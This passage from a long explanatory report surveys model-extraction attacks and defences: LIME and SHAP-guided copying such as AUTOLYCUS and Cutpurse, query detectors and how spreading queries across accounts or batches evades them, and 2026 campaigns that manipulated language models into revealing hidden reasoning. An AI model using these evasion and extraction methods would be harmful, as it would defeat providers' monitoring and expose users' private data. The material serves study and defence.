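Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, tested a more elaborate defence. The owner trains a neural network with differential privacy to generate the counterfactuals. These should then not closely resemble people in the private data.

The copier in their experiment knew nothing about the population. It sent 1,000 random inputs and trained a small network to match the target's probabilities on the counterfactuals. The copy improved when the counterfactuals were ordinary ones. Oksuz and colleagues summarise the results as showing that private counterfactuals reduced the copy's agreement with the target towards the level it had reached without any. Ezzeddine and colleagues also report that privacy made the counterfactuals worse as explanations.

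These two effects are probably the same. Differential privacy protects individual training records, not the lender's rule. If the private generator gave A, B and C exact advice, their three letters would still reveal the rule. So the rule must be protected by the advice being less accurate or less typical of real people, and differential privacy does not guarantee that protection. An applicant who follows such advice may do more than the lender requires, or still be refused the loan. The defence makes more sense for a lender mainly worried about exposing its past customers.

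### Limits on queries, and applicants who compare letters

A query limit can slow down an attack on a complicated model. If each account may ask for advice five times, 1,000 queries take 200 accounts and 400 take 80. Aïvodji and colleagues think a determined copier would open the accounts under different names. Software that looks for suspicious patterns doesn't help much either, because in their attack the copier chooses all the queries in advance and can draw them from real records, so each one looks like an ordinary application.

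Checking identities and payslips before giving advice would be more effective, since it rules out made-up people. But honest applicants could no longer explore their options anonymously, and those who wanted to see the effect of correcting a mistake might also run into the limit. An owner can also plant a watermark, a hidden pattern that makes a copy recognisable because the copy inherits it. Aïvodji and colleagues note that this catches only copiers who offer the copy to the public.

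Limiting the number of letters per person would not usefully protect a linear rule with three features. A lender that gives numerical advice must send each person at least one letter, and A, B and C needed only one each. They needed no queries to the lender beyond their own applications. A real scorecard with 20 features might take about 20 letters under the same kind of distance, a small number for an online forum to collect.

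Pooled letters are useful even when there are too few to recover the rule. Otto and colleagues give a method to determine which other people a lender using a linear model would certainly approve or reject. It works with any collection of past decisions and advice, even if the copier did not choose the cases. The method finds every set of weights consistent with the letters and checks whether they all give the same answer for the new person.

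People may want a copy of a lender's model for reasons unrelated to theft or gaming the rule. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that applying for a credit card lowers the applicant's credit score, so a crowdsourced copy could let people estimate their chances before they apply, without giving the lender any personal information. If a lender prevented applicants from comparing letters, they would have to apply to find out, and those who were rejected would have a lower score for their next application.

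## Testing whether LIME and SHAP explanations help a copier

A lender that does not want to give applicants exact targets can tell them which features most affected its decision. LIME and SHAP can identify these features for almost any kind of model. Neither returns the model's gradient or a point near its decision boundary, so they should help a copier less than gradients or counterfactuals do. But an attack published in 2023 used them to copy several models with few queries. In November 2026, another team analyzed that attack and found that the explanations had given the copier little it could not have produced without them.

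### What one applicant receives

Take the invented lender's rejected applicant, with income 4, debts 3 and three years of employment. The SHAP values below are the ones calculated earlier, and the LIME output is made up but has the usual form:

| Feature | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | −6 | "debts > 2": −0.45 |
| Years employed | −2 | "2 < years ≤ 4": −0.12 |
| Income | 0 | "3 < income ≤ 4": 0.01 |

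Both explanations rank the features, but LIME also gives a range for each one. According to LIME's documentation, the software by default splits every continuous feature at its quartiles, which it calculates from data the owner supplies, usually the training data. Each of the four resulting bins holds about a quarter of the records, and the explanation assigns a weight to the bin containing the applicant's value.

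The 2 in "debts > 2" is the level of debt that a quarter of the people in the owner's data exceeded. An applicant could easily mistake it for the lender's limit, which is 2.33 for someone with this applicant's income and employment history.

### How AUTOLYCUS works

In *AUTOLYCUS*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023) use LIME and SHAP explanations to choose their next queries to the target model. Their copier knows the target's model type and roughly what values each feature can take. It sees the target's labels but doesn't need its probabilities.

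1. The copier starts with a few records of each class (one for LIME and five for SHAP in the main experiments) and sends the first to the target.
2. The target returns a label and an explanation, and the copier picks the three most influential features.
3. The copier makes new versions of the record by changing those features. With LIME, it moves a value just past an edge of its bin. SHAP gives no edges, so the copier adds or subtracts a fixed amount.
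4. The new records join a queue, and the copier sends them in turn. It limits how many it collects of each class, so that common classes do not crowd out rare ones.
5. When the query budget runs out, the copier trains a surrogate of the target's type on all the labelled records.

One target model recommends a crop for a field from measurements of its soil and weather. It recommended oranges for a record with a humidity of 91.71. LIME's lower bin edge for humidity was about 88.5, so the copier next queried the same record with a humidity of 88.49.

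The results looked impressive next to those of older attacks:

| Target | AUTOLYCUS | Older attack, exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, iris flowers | 100% fidelity, 10 queries | 246 queries |
| Logistic regression, Adult income | 99.8% fidelity, 1,000 queries | 1,485 queries |
| Decision tree, Adult income | 93.7% fidelity, 1,000 queries | 18,323 queries |

Part of the saving on the last tree comes from settling for an approximate copy. The comparison for a logistic regression on breast cancer data seems to be wrong. The team reached 99.2% fidelity with 100 queries and claimed that solving equations would take at least 6.4 times as many. They had no equation-solving figure for that dataset, so they guessed that it lay between the counts for two other datasets. But Tramèr and colleagues' method needs only 31 exact probabilities for a model with 30 features. AUTOLYCUS may therefore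 have needed three times as many queries as the older attack, although it has the advantage of not needing probabilities. In their later survey, Oksuz and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate a ratio for this dataset.

The attack's designers acknowledge several limits. It can miss rare branches of a large tree, and it fails on images, where a single pixel means little. Its success also depends on settings such as the number of features to change. On a logistic regression for the Adult data, changing only the top feature never got fidelity above 77%, while changing the top five reached 95%. Most explanation tools on commercial platforms are meant for a model's developers, so an outside customer may never see their output.

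Oksuz and colleagues tried to stop the attack by adding random noise to LIME's bin edges. The copies got better when they added fresh noise for every query, because the noise made the queries more varied. This was an early sign that the copier did not need the exact edges.

### Testing one part at a time

AUTOLYCUS combines explanations with a method of searching for useful queries, so its success does not show which of the two was responsible. *Cutpurse*, by Magara and four colleagues at the University of Tübingen, tests the parts separately. The team used six datasets and five families of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they trained ten target models on different samples of the data. The copier could make 1,000 queries, or 100 for the small breast cancer dataset.

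In each comparison, two copiers had the same starting records, query budget and random choices, and differed in one respect:

| Comparison | Average difference in fidelity (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing features by SHAP ranking instead of at random | −0.16 | −1.77 to +1.35 |
| Choosing features by LIME ranking instead of at random | −0.64 | −2.53 to +1.18 |
| Stepping from LIME's bin edges instead of from the current value | +6.66 | +2.70 to +11.14 |
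| Using the service's bin edges instead of the copier's own | −0.71 | −1.51 to +0.01 |

On average, knowing which features mattered most did not help the copier. One possible reason is that a copier who keeps changing the most influential features learns little about the others, while random choices eventually cover them all. But the results varied widely. On a dataset about poisonous mushrooms, the SHAP ranking raised fidelity by 9.8 points for decision trees and lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression. The researchers found no rule for predicting which targets a ranking would help to copy.

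The bin edges helped, especially on the crop data, where they added between 15 and 41 points. The gain was probably this large partly because the alternative was weak. The copier without edges changed each value by one unit, and changing a field's rainfall from 101 to 102 will rarely change the recommended crop. A copier who jumps to a bin edge explores a different part of the range.

LIME's default edges are quartiles of the owner's data, calculated without the target model, so anyone with similar data can estimate them. To test this, the researchers gave the copier a separate tenth of the data to calculate its own edges for the 12 combinations where the service's edges had clearly helped. For logistic regression on crops, the service's edges added 40.9 points and the copier's own added 41.9. Edges the copier calculated from only 17 records, one per crop, added 40.7.

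Some targets needed more data. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, edges calculated from one record per digit added 12.9 points, while the service's edges added 18.6. Someone copying a lender's model might need no records for some features, because official statistics often include income quartiles.

LIME also has an entropy setting, which chooses bins by how well they separate the target's labels. These bin edges depend on the model, but the copier could imitate them using the labels it had received for two starting records per class. Across seven combinations, the service's entropy edges did between 2.7 points worse and 3.7 points better than the copier's.

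### When the copier has little data

The service's edges helped the copier more when it had no data on most of the classes. In the harshest test, the copier had records for only six of the 17 crops or four of the ten digits. The service's edges then beat the copier's own in all eight combinations tested, by 5.41 points on average. With 11 crops or seven digits, the advantage was only 1.18 points.

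Even in the harshest test, using the copier's own bin edges raised fidelity by 20.4 points over using none. Lacking starting records for some classes lowered fidelity by about 20 points by itself, more than lacking the service's bin edges did. An owner whose training data is hard to imitate therefore has some protection even if it publishes LIME explanations. Such an owner also has the most reason to withhold its bin edges.

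### What counts as leakage

These comparisons come close to measuring marginal leakage, the benefit of the explanation to an otherwise identical copier. But that definition can mislead, because the result depends on how well the copier uses what it already knows. If the copier without an explanation can only take steps of one unit, LIME's edges seem to leak 6.66 points of fidelity. If the same copier calculates quartiles from records it already has, the leakage is about zero in the cases where the edges had seemed most useful.

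Measuring how much an explanation leaks requires a strong attack without explanations for comparison. If a test only removes the explanation from an attack designed around it, the result will tend to exaggerate what the explanation gives away. In a fair test, the copier working without explanations has tried to replace the missing information.

### Copying without any explanation

The Tübingen team went on to build such a copier. Their attack, also called Cutpurse, adds two methods of finding useful queries to the copier's own bin edges:

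- It creates varied records by mixing the values of two existing ones or changing the values of one. It then picks those furthest from anything it has already asked about, while staying fairly close to its starting records.
- It takes two records with different labels and searches between them for the point where the label changes, halving the gap eight times.

The copier spends the rest of its budget as in AUTOLYCUS, but it chooses features at random and calculates the edges itself.

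On the four datasets with continuous features, this attack beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.93 points on average. For logistic regression on crops, it reached 91.6% fidelity, compared with 80.4% for AUTOLYCUS. It lost by 2.5 points on the two datasets with only categorical features, where quartiles mean little because the software numbers categories such as colours in an arbitrary order. It can also lose when limited to 100 queries, since its two extra searches may use more than half of them.

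The gain of 6.93 points does not measure how much an explanation leaks, because the two attacks search differently and change values by different amounts. When the researchers gave AUTOLYCUS the better step size for each target, the advantage on continuous data shrank to 3.29 points.

A simpler version of AUTOLYCUS, which keeps its search but uses random features and the copier's own edges, is a more informative test of the explanations. Across all 30 combinations, it did 0.46 points better than AUTOLYCUS with full LIME explanations, a difference well within the margin of error.

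### What withholding explanations would achieve

Hiding LIME's bin edges can weaken AUTOLYCUS without giving the model much protection, because a copier who can still get predictions can switch to an attack that doesn't use explanations. For logistic regression on crops, hiding the edges cut AUTOLYCUS's fidelity from 80.4% to 39.5%, but the explanation-free attack still reaches 91.6%. An owner who tested only AUTOLYCUS would therefore overestimate the defense, which also makes the explanation less informative for honest users.

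The predictions in these experiments came with probabilities, which can reveal much more than LIME or SHAP. After 100 queries, the copy made without explanations agreed with the breast cancer logistic regression on only 78% of test cases. With 31 exact probabilities, a copier could reproduce the same model perfectly by solving equations. An owner worried about copying should therefore consider withholding or rounding the probabilities before withholding the explanations. AUTOLYCUS would still work, since it uses only labels, but a copier would lose a method that needs far fewer queries.

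*Cutpurse* limits its conclusions to tabular data and the default settings of LIME and SHAP. Its copier knows the target's model family, receives probabilities and has some records like those in the training data. The researchers did not test neural networks. The breast cancer results are imprecise because the test set has only 85 cases, so a single disagreement changes fidelity by more than a percentage point.

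The experiments also cover only one way of using an explanation. The copier uses the order of the SHAP values and ignores their sizes. SHAP values could therefore still expose a model as simple as the invented lender's, whose weights can be worked out from those sizes.

A copier can also train the surrogate to reproduce the explanations along with the predictions. Oksuz and colleagues single out one study of image classifiers for cleanly comparing copies trained with and without explanations. In that study, adding the explanations raised the copy's accuracy by 9.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on the similar CIFAR-100, but by less than two points on two easier datasets. Allana and colleagues concluded in 2025 that attacks with explanations need fewer queries than attacks with predictions alone. That is still true of raw gradients, but the evidence no longer supports it for feature rankings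 on tabular data.

### Recognising a copier by the queries

An owner that keeps answering queries can try to detect copiers. AUTOLYCUS should be fairly easy to spot because it sends long runs of records that differ in only a few values. But an applicant who tries different debt amounts in an online calculator does the same on a smaller scale. The best recent detection tests used text sent to language models, so they only roughly indicate how well a lender could detect copying.

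Older detectors such as PRADA look for unusual query patterns in one account at a time. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compares a batch of 1,500 incoming queries, from one or many accounts, with past ordinary traffic. It raised false alarms on 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of copying queries. It caught 94% of batches when a tenth of the queries came from a copier and 59% when a twentieth did. A version of PRADA adapted to the same test caught 78% of the batches that were entirely copying and raised false alarms on 7.3% of ordinary ones.

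A patient copier of a tabular model could stay below these shares. One who needs 1,000 queries could send 15 in each batch of 1,500 and finish after 67 batches. Those queries would make up 1% of each batch, a smaller share than any that Liu and her co-authors tested.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used a harder test based on real chatbot conversations. Fifty accounts shared the copying, and each sent no more queries than an ordinary user. Detectors that looked at one account at a time caught almost nothing. Three detectors that looked for groups of accounts with similar interests caught simple copying in 86% to 100% of weeks, and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without copying, or roughly once a year.

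In the same study, Liu and colleagues' method raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks, far more than in its original test. Khilar found that a threshold set using data from the early weeks soon goes out of date because ordinary users' interests change. A detector's published error rate may therefore not hold for a real service.

Copiers can also adapt. When half of each account's queries were ordinary questions, two of the three group detectors caught nothing, and the best caught 50% to 57% of the campaigns in the main test. When a copier started slowly while the detector was still learning what normal traffic looked like, the best detector's success rate fell from 98% to 32%. Copying accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in the successful tests. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught them reliably without too many false alarms.

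Honest testing can look like copying. When ten accounts evaluated the model with a standard set of maths questions, the three detectors raised alarms in 87% to 100% of weeks. An auditor who sent a lender hundreds of systematic, made-up applications might well look suspicious too. If the lender automatically blocked suspicious accounts, it could stop people from checking for discrimination and still miss a careful copier.

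Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, suggest the milder response of keeping a suspicious account open but adding noise to the scores it receives. In one experiment, they set the noise so that an image classifier kept 75% of its usual accuracy, and the accuracy of a copy trained on its answers fell from 60.5% to about 50%. When the noise changed with each query, a copier could average it away, as with noisy saliency maps, and 16 queries per image restored nearly all of the copy's accuracy. Using the same noise every time an image was submitted prevented this.

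The noise also changes some answers, so a customer whom the detector flags by mistake gets more wrong ones. A company that sorts photographs might accept that risk, but a lender could hardly do so with real applicants, because it would be approving and rejecting some of them at random.

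## Withholding a language model's reasoning to prevent copying

Language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run to many pages as the model splits up a problem, tries something, finds a mistake and starts again. Users can read it to check the answer, but competitors can also train their own models on it. This is largely why OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show customers only a short summary.

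LIME and SHAP feature rankings, which only describe the target model's behaviour, barely helped people copy tabular models. Reasoning traces are more of a concern because each one is a complete example of what the copier wants the copy to do.

### Why the steps teach more than the answer

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Suppose the teacher is asked how much a customer owes in total on a $12,000 loan for three years at 6% simple interest a year, with a fee of 2% of the loan. The answer is $14,400. A student that sees only the question and the answer could fit them with the rule "add a fifth to the loan". If the same loan ran for five years, that rule would still give $14,400, but the right answer would be $15,840.

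The trace contains the missing steps: a year's interest is $720, three years' interest is $2,160, and the fee is $240. A student model that learns to write out these steps can handle a five-year loan. Enough answers to varied questions would also rule out "add a fifth", but the steps rule it out much sooner.

In training, the student adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's text more probable. For a question *q*, a trace *r* and an answer *a*, it tries to increase

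$$\log p(r, a \mid q) = \log p(r \mid q) + \log p(a \mid q, r).$$

Without the trace, the student has to learn to predict the answer *a* directly from the question *q*. The trace makes the last term, which predicts the answer, easy to learn because the answer follows almost directly from the steps. The first term, which predicts the trace, splits into one small prediction for each token (a word or part of a word), so a trace of 500 tokens gives the student 500 predictions to learn from, though it learns little from many of them.

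The student is usually another large language model, as hard to interpret as its teacher. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download the parameters of its Kimi models, but nobody can read rules from them as they could from a decision tree. Distillation therefore copies the teacher's abilities much more than it reveals the teacher's logic, which suits a copier who cares more about accuracy than fidelity.

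The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier collects and how much computing power it has for training. They also depend on how much reasoning the visible outputs already show, which is none for a bare number but a lot for a computer program or a long proof.

### How much exact reasoning adds to a summary

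In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a post from November 2026, OpenAI describes an internal study that comes close to measuring how much more a model leaks when its reasoning traces are exposed. OpenAI trained two versions of the same pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from what customers normally see: the final responses, the tool interactions and summaries of the reasoning. The other had the teacher's exact reasoning.

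The Spanish news site OKDiario reports the results in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). After the students were first trained to imitate the teacher's text, the one with the exact reasoning usually did better. Both were then trained further by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever works when a model attempts tasks. After that, the student with the exact reasoning did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and the other student did better at lower levels. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions the lead at higher levels but not the loss at lower ones.

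OpenAI concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. That conclusion is fair, but the result is weaker than the company's emphasis on hidden reasoning suggests. A competitor that can afford reinforcement learning seems able to gain much of the skill from the output any customer sees. Still, the exact reasoning helped when the model ran with a lot of computing power, which is probably how a competitor that wants the strongest possible model would run it.

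### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By its count, they had more than 16 million exchanges with the model:

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
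| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and vision, and later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic does not mention any attempt by MiniMax to obtain Claude's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning traces would therefore have done little to stop the largest of the three campaigns.

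Anthropic says it identified the developers from IP addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure they used, and in some cases from what other companies had seen. It did not publish the underlying records. It also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so this is only modest evidence of copying.

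Other accusations followed the same pattern. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a campaign of 29 million queries, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Running 29 Million Fake Queries to Clone Claude*.

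In September, in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, OpenAI accused operators of manipulating its models into reproducing hidden, protected reasoning in a readable form, without breaking its encryption or getting into stored conversations. It saw 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, then found related activity across more than 15,000 users, as The Tribune reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI says it had stopped the campaign by July 28.

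That is about four requests per user over two days. Anthropic's September report describes similarly light traffic per account. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six requests per account per day. Tom's Hardware gives these figures in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They fit Khilar's finding that detectors that look at one account at a time miss copying spread over many. Relaying customers' requests is different from training on the answers, but a company that relays them can easily do both.

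OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the July activity to people associated with Moonshot, but was unsure whether all the operators belonged to the same group. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. It said the attempts were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. Its post is therefore evidence that people tried to extract reasoning, but not that any Kimi model learned from it.

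### Denials and the defence of distillation

Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce said the American allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

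Researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. Using 90 questions, they gave several open-weight models the first few words of a proprietary model's hidden reasoning, according to The Indian Express. For some prompts, Kimi K3 continued much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol had. An American model called Inkling and a model from DeepSeek did not resemble Claude in this way, so not all reasoning models share this similarity.

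The researchers nevertheless wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". Kimi K3 could have picked up the phrasing from transcripts that other people had posted online, for example. The DeepSeek result does not rule out distillation by DeepSeek either, because a model can learn from a teacher's answers without sounding like the teacher's reasoning. Outsiders need the hidden traces to make this comparison, so secrecy makes such questions harder to settle.

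Anthropic calls distillation itself "widely used and legitimate", and AI companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, notes that OpenAI and others sell distillation tools to business customers, but it regards unauthorised distillation as one of the ways China can catch up (CNAS, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called distillation an important principle of the open-source ecosystem and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Meta has released open models of its own, so he is not neutral either.

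The companies making these accusations have also trained on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. This makes it hard for these companies to argue that training on someone else's output without consent is wrong in itself, though it does not excuse fake accounts or settle whether copying through queries is unlawful.

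Anthropic and OpenAI also make a safety argument, warning that a student model can acquire dangerous skills without the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled the cyber skills of leading American models, and a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

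Distillation makes dangerous skills cheaper to acquire. But the student model's developer chooses to leave out the safeguards, and a developer who trained a model from scratch could do the same. The safety argument therefore supports slowing the spread of dangerous skills by any route, and it is much weaker against distilling a model's ability to write essays or make spreadsheets.

### How well the new protections work

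In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new measures had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic had restricted how reasoning can move between accounts and conversations, added classifiers that block extraction attempts, and sped up its bans on networks of fake accounts. The range is wide, since a campaign that used to collect a million traces would still collect 100,000 after a 90% cut but only 10,000 after a 99% cut.

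The figure also covers only reasoning. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is now "10 to 100 times lower". A copier who trains on Claude's finished code could carry on. KultureGeek, in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, adds that these are Anthropic's own measurements on its own platform, and that copiers may have moved to other providers. The true reduction is also smaller if some copiers have found methods that Anthropic does not detect.

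OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning produced in response to the current request, OKDiario reports that the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. All these figures come from OpenAI's own tests.

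They are large improvements, and because the attackers adapted to the model's responses, the tests were harder to pass than a fixed list of attacks would have been. But copiers can make many attempts. If attempts succeeded independently, a million of them would still yield about 2,000 traces at a 0.2% success rate and 9,000 at 0.9%. Account bans and limits on attempts therefore still matter. Good results against known methods also don't guarantee much about new ones. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic admits it does not know how long its protections will hold.

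Closing these gaps also protects users. A trace may contain private information from the conversation or confidential instructions from the business that runs the service. The Tübingen researchers warned that someone could use the weakness they found to recover passwords, and the companies have since changed their systems. OpenAI says it fixed a flaw that could have let someone who already had another user's encrypted reasoning recover its contents.

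### What users lose

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), of Xi'an Jiaotong University and Microsoft, write in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* that reasoning traces help users follow, verify and learn from a model's work. They add that replacing the traces with brief summaries deprives users of useful information.

Suppose the model in the loan example applies the 2% fee every year instead of once and answers $14,880. A summary might read "I added the interest and the fee to the amount borrowed", which would also describe the correct calculation. The trace would show a fee of $720, so the customer could spot the error without redoing the whole calculation.

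A reader can use a model's reasoning trace to check whether the written steps support its answer. The trace can omit the model's actual reasons, and it may be longer than most people want to read. OpenAI trains its models to explain their answers but refuse to reveal their reasoning. These explanations are a weaker substitute for the trace because the model writes them afterwards and may leave out the step that went wrong.

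A company could give the model's full reasoning traces to auditors under a confidentiality agreement and summaries to everyone else. Auditors could then look for systematic faults, though that would not help an individual customer who was given a wrong loan figure.

The protections also inconvenience some honest users. Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since September 24 it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated extraction attempts expensive, so customers may pay for requests it wrongly refused. Clubic reports that several developers also had to rewrite software that relied on the old handling of reasoning.

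### Altering the reasoning instead of hiding it

Some researchers want to keep showing a trace but change it so that a student model learns less from it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, rewrite the teacher's reasoning while keeping the answers correct. They found that simply instructing a language model to do the rewriting strongly hindered distillation without making the teacher's answers worse. Ding and colleagues also reformulate traces, aiming to preserve the information human readers need.

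Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, alter only a few key sentences of a reasoning trace and try to make the changes hard to detect, because a copier who could spot the altered sentences could delete them. But an honest reader cannot spot them either, so someone who uses the trace to check an answer may be checking a step the model never took.

Owners also have the practical problem of not knowing what student model a copier will train. *Protecting the Trace*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, points out that existing methods require either heavy retraining or a stand-in for the student model.

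Tests can also overstate how well these defences work. The usual test trains a student on all the altered outputs equally. *The Distillation Game* instead let the student give more weight to the examples it could learn most from. On two sets of maths problems, such students recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than the usual test had suggested. The defences that need the most computation also lost much of their advantage over one that needs little, which steers the teacher away from text that would help a student learn. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop. In the case of AUTOLYCUS, too, a defence that worked against one attack did little against a better one.

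Altered reasoning may be more useful as evidence of copying. Ma and colleagues also put a watermark in their traces and, in their tests, detected it in student models with no false alarms. If a watermark in Claude's reasoning turned up in Kimi K3, it would be much stronger evidence than similar phrasing, though Moonshot could still have got the text from someone else. Watermarks suit this dispute because anyone can download and test an open-weight model.

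The American security agencies that warned about distillation recommend that a provider make targeted changes to responses when it suspects copying, so most customers would still get an honest explanation. A customer whom the provider wrongly suspected would be worse off than with a summary, because they would have no reason to think the explanation had been altered.

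## What people in a Kenyan field experiment did when told the decision rule

An owner may also want to hide a rule from its own users, who could change what the model measures about them to get a better decision. Researchers call this gaming, and technology companies often cite it to justify their reluctance to explain their algorithms, as Sax and Wang note in *From threat to opportunity* (2025). Few studies have tested what people do once they know a rule that affects their income. In a field experiment in Nairobi, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight told some participants exactly how a rule would score them and let others guess (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, 2025).

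### Cash for looking like a high earner

The researchers recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones and installed an app that recorded their phone use, including calls, texts, apps and battery levels. The app resembled those of Kenyan digital lenders, which calculate credit scores from such data. Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so it paid cash rewards instead.

In the first phase, participants received either a flat payment or a reward for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. In the second phase, a weekly message offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app guessed that the participant was a high earner. Other messages offered the same for seeming intelligent, married or good with technology. Everyone who took part got at least 50 shillings.

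The experiment randomly assigned participants to a transparent or an opaque group. The transparent group saw the decision rule's formula in plain language and could move sliders to see how much different behaviour would earn. The opaque group saw only the target and the maximum reward.

The researchers also chose at random which of two rules set the payment. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum and drops the less useful features. To identify high earners, it paid about $3, plus 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 cents for each text received, minus 0.395 cents for each text sent. The other rule, which the researchers call strategy-robust, was designed to account for people trying to game it.

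### When changing a behaviour is worth the trouble

In the model behind the robust rule, people change a behaviour as long as the reward for the next step exceeds its cost. Suppose someone naturally makes $x_0$ calls a week, and the rule pays β for each call. If they make $x$ calls instead, the payoff is

$$\beta x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,(x - x_0)^2,$$

where *c* measures how hard calls are to change. The first extra call costs almost nothing, but each further one costs more. The best choice is $x_0 + \beta/c$, where one more call would cost as much as it earned.

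The first phase gave a *c* of 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. The model therefore predicts that the ordinary rule will lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035) but make only 1.3 more calls (0.625 ÷ 0.48), even though the rule gives a call more weight than a text.

Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. A participant who sends few texts may therefore have a high income or may just be good at gaming the rule. If everybody had changed by the same amount, the owner could have subtracted that amount without losing accuracy.

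An ordinary rule has the smallest error on the behaviour in the training data. The robust rule has the smallest expected error after people have responded to it. If *y* is the amount the owner would ideally pay, its weights minimise the average of

$$\big(y - \alpha - \beta\,(x_0 + \beta/c)\big)^2,$$

where α is a fixed payment. For income, this cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 cents to 0.107. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are harder to change, and kept most of the weight on calls.

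An owner could instead exclude every feature that is easy to fake, but would lose the information in those features. Many companies keep the rule secret and retrain it as behaviour changes. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show severe gaming, an ordinary rule's squared error rose from 0.25 in training to about 4,200 in use, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. Repeated retraining kept switching between two kinds of bad rule.

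### How behaviour changed

The table shows the average weekly changes under the ordinary rule for income:

| Behaviour | Effect on payment | Change without knowing the rule | Change when told the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | +0.625 cents each | −4.7 | +13.7 |
| Texts sent | −0.395 cents each | +12.5 | −17.5 |
| Texts received | +0.065 cents each | +17.4 | −6.5 |

People who knew the rule made more calls and sent fewer texts, which the rule rewarded. Those who had to guess did the opposite. None of these changes is statistically significant on its own, but the pattern held across all the targets. 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was disclosed, compared with 39% when it was secret.

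The rewards for gaming were small. At these rates, the average changes among people who knew the income rule would have earned them about 15 cents a week. A loan applicant just below a lender's threshold has much more to gain, so this part of the experiment may understate how hard people would try to game a lender's model.

### What disclosure cost the owner

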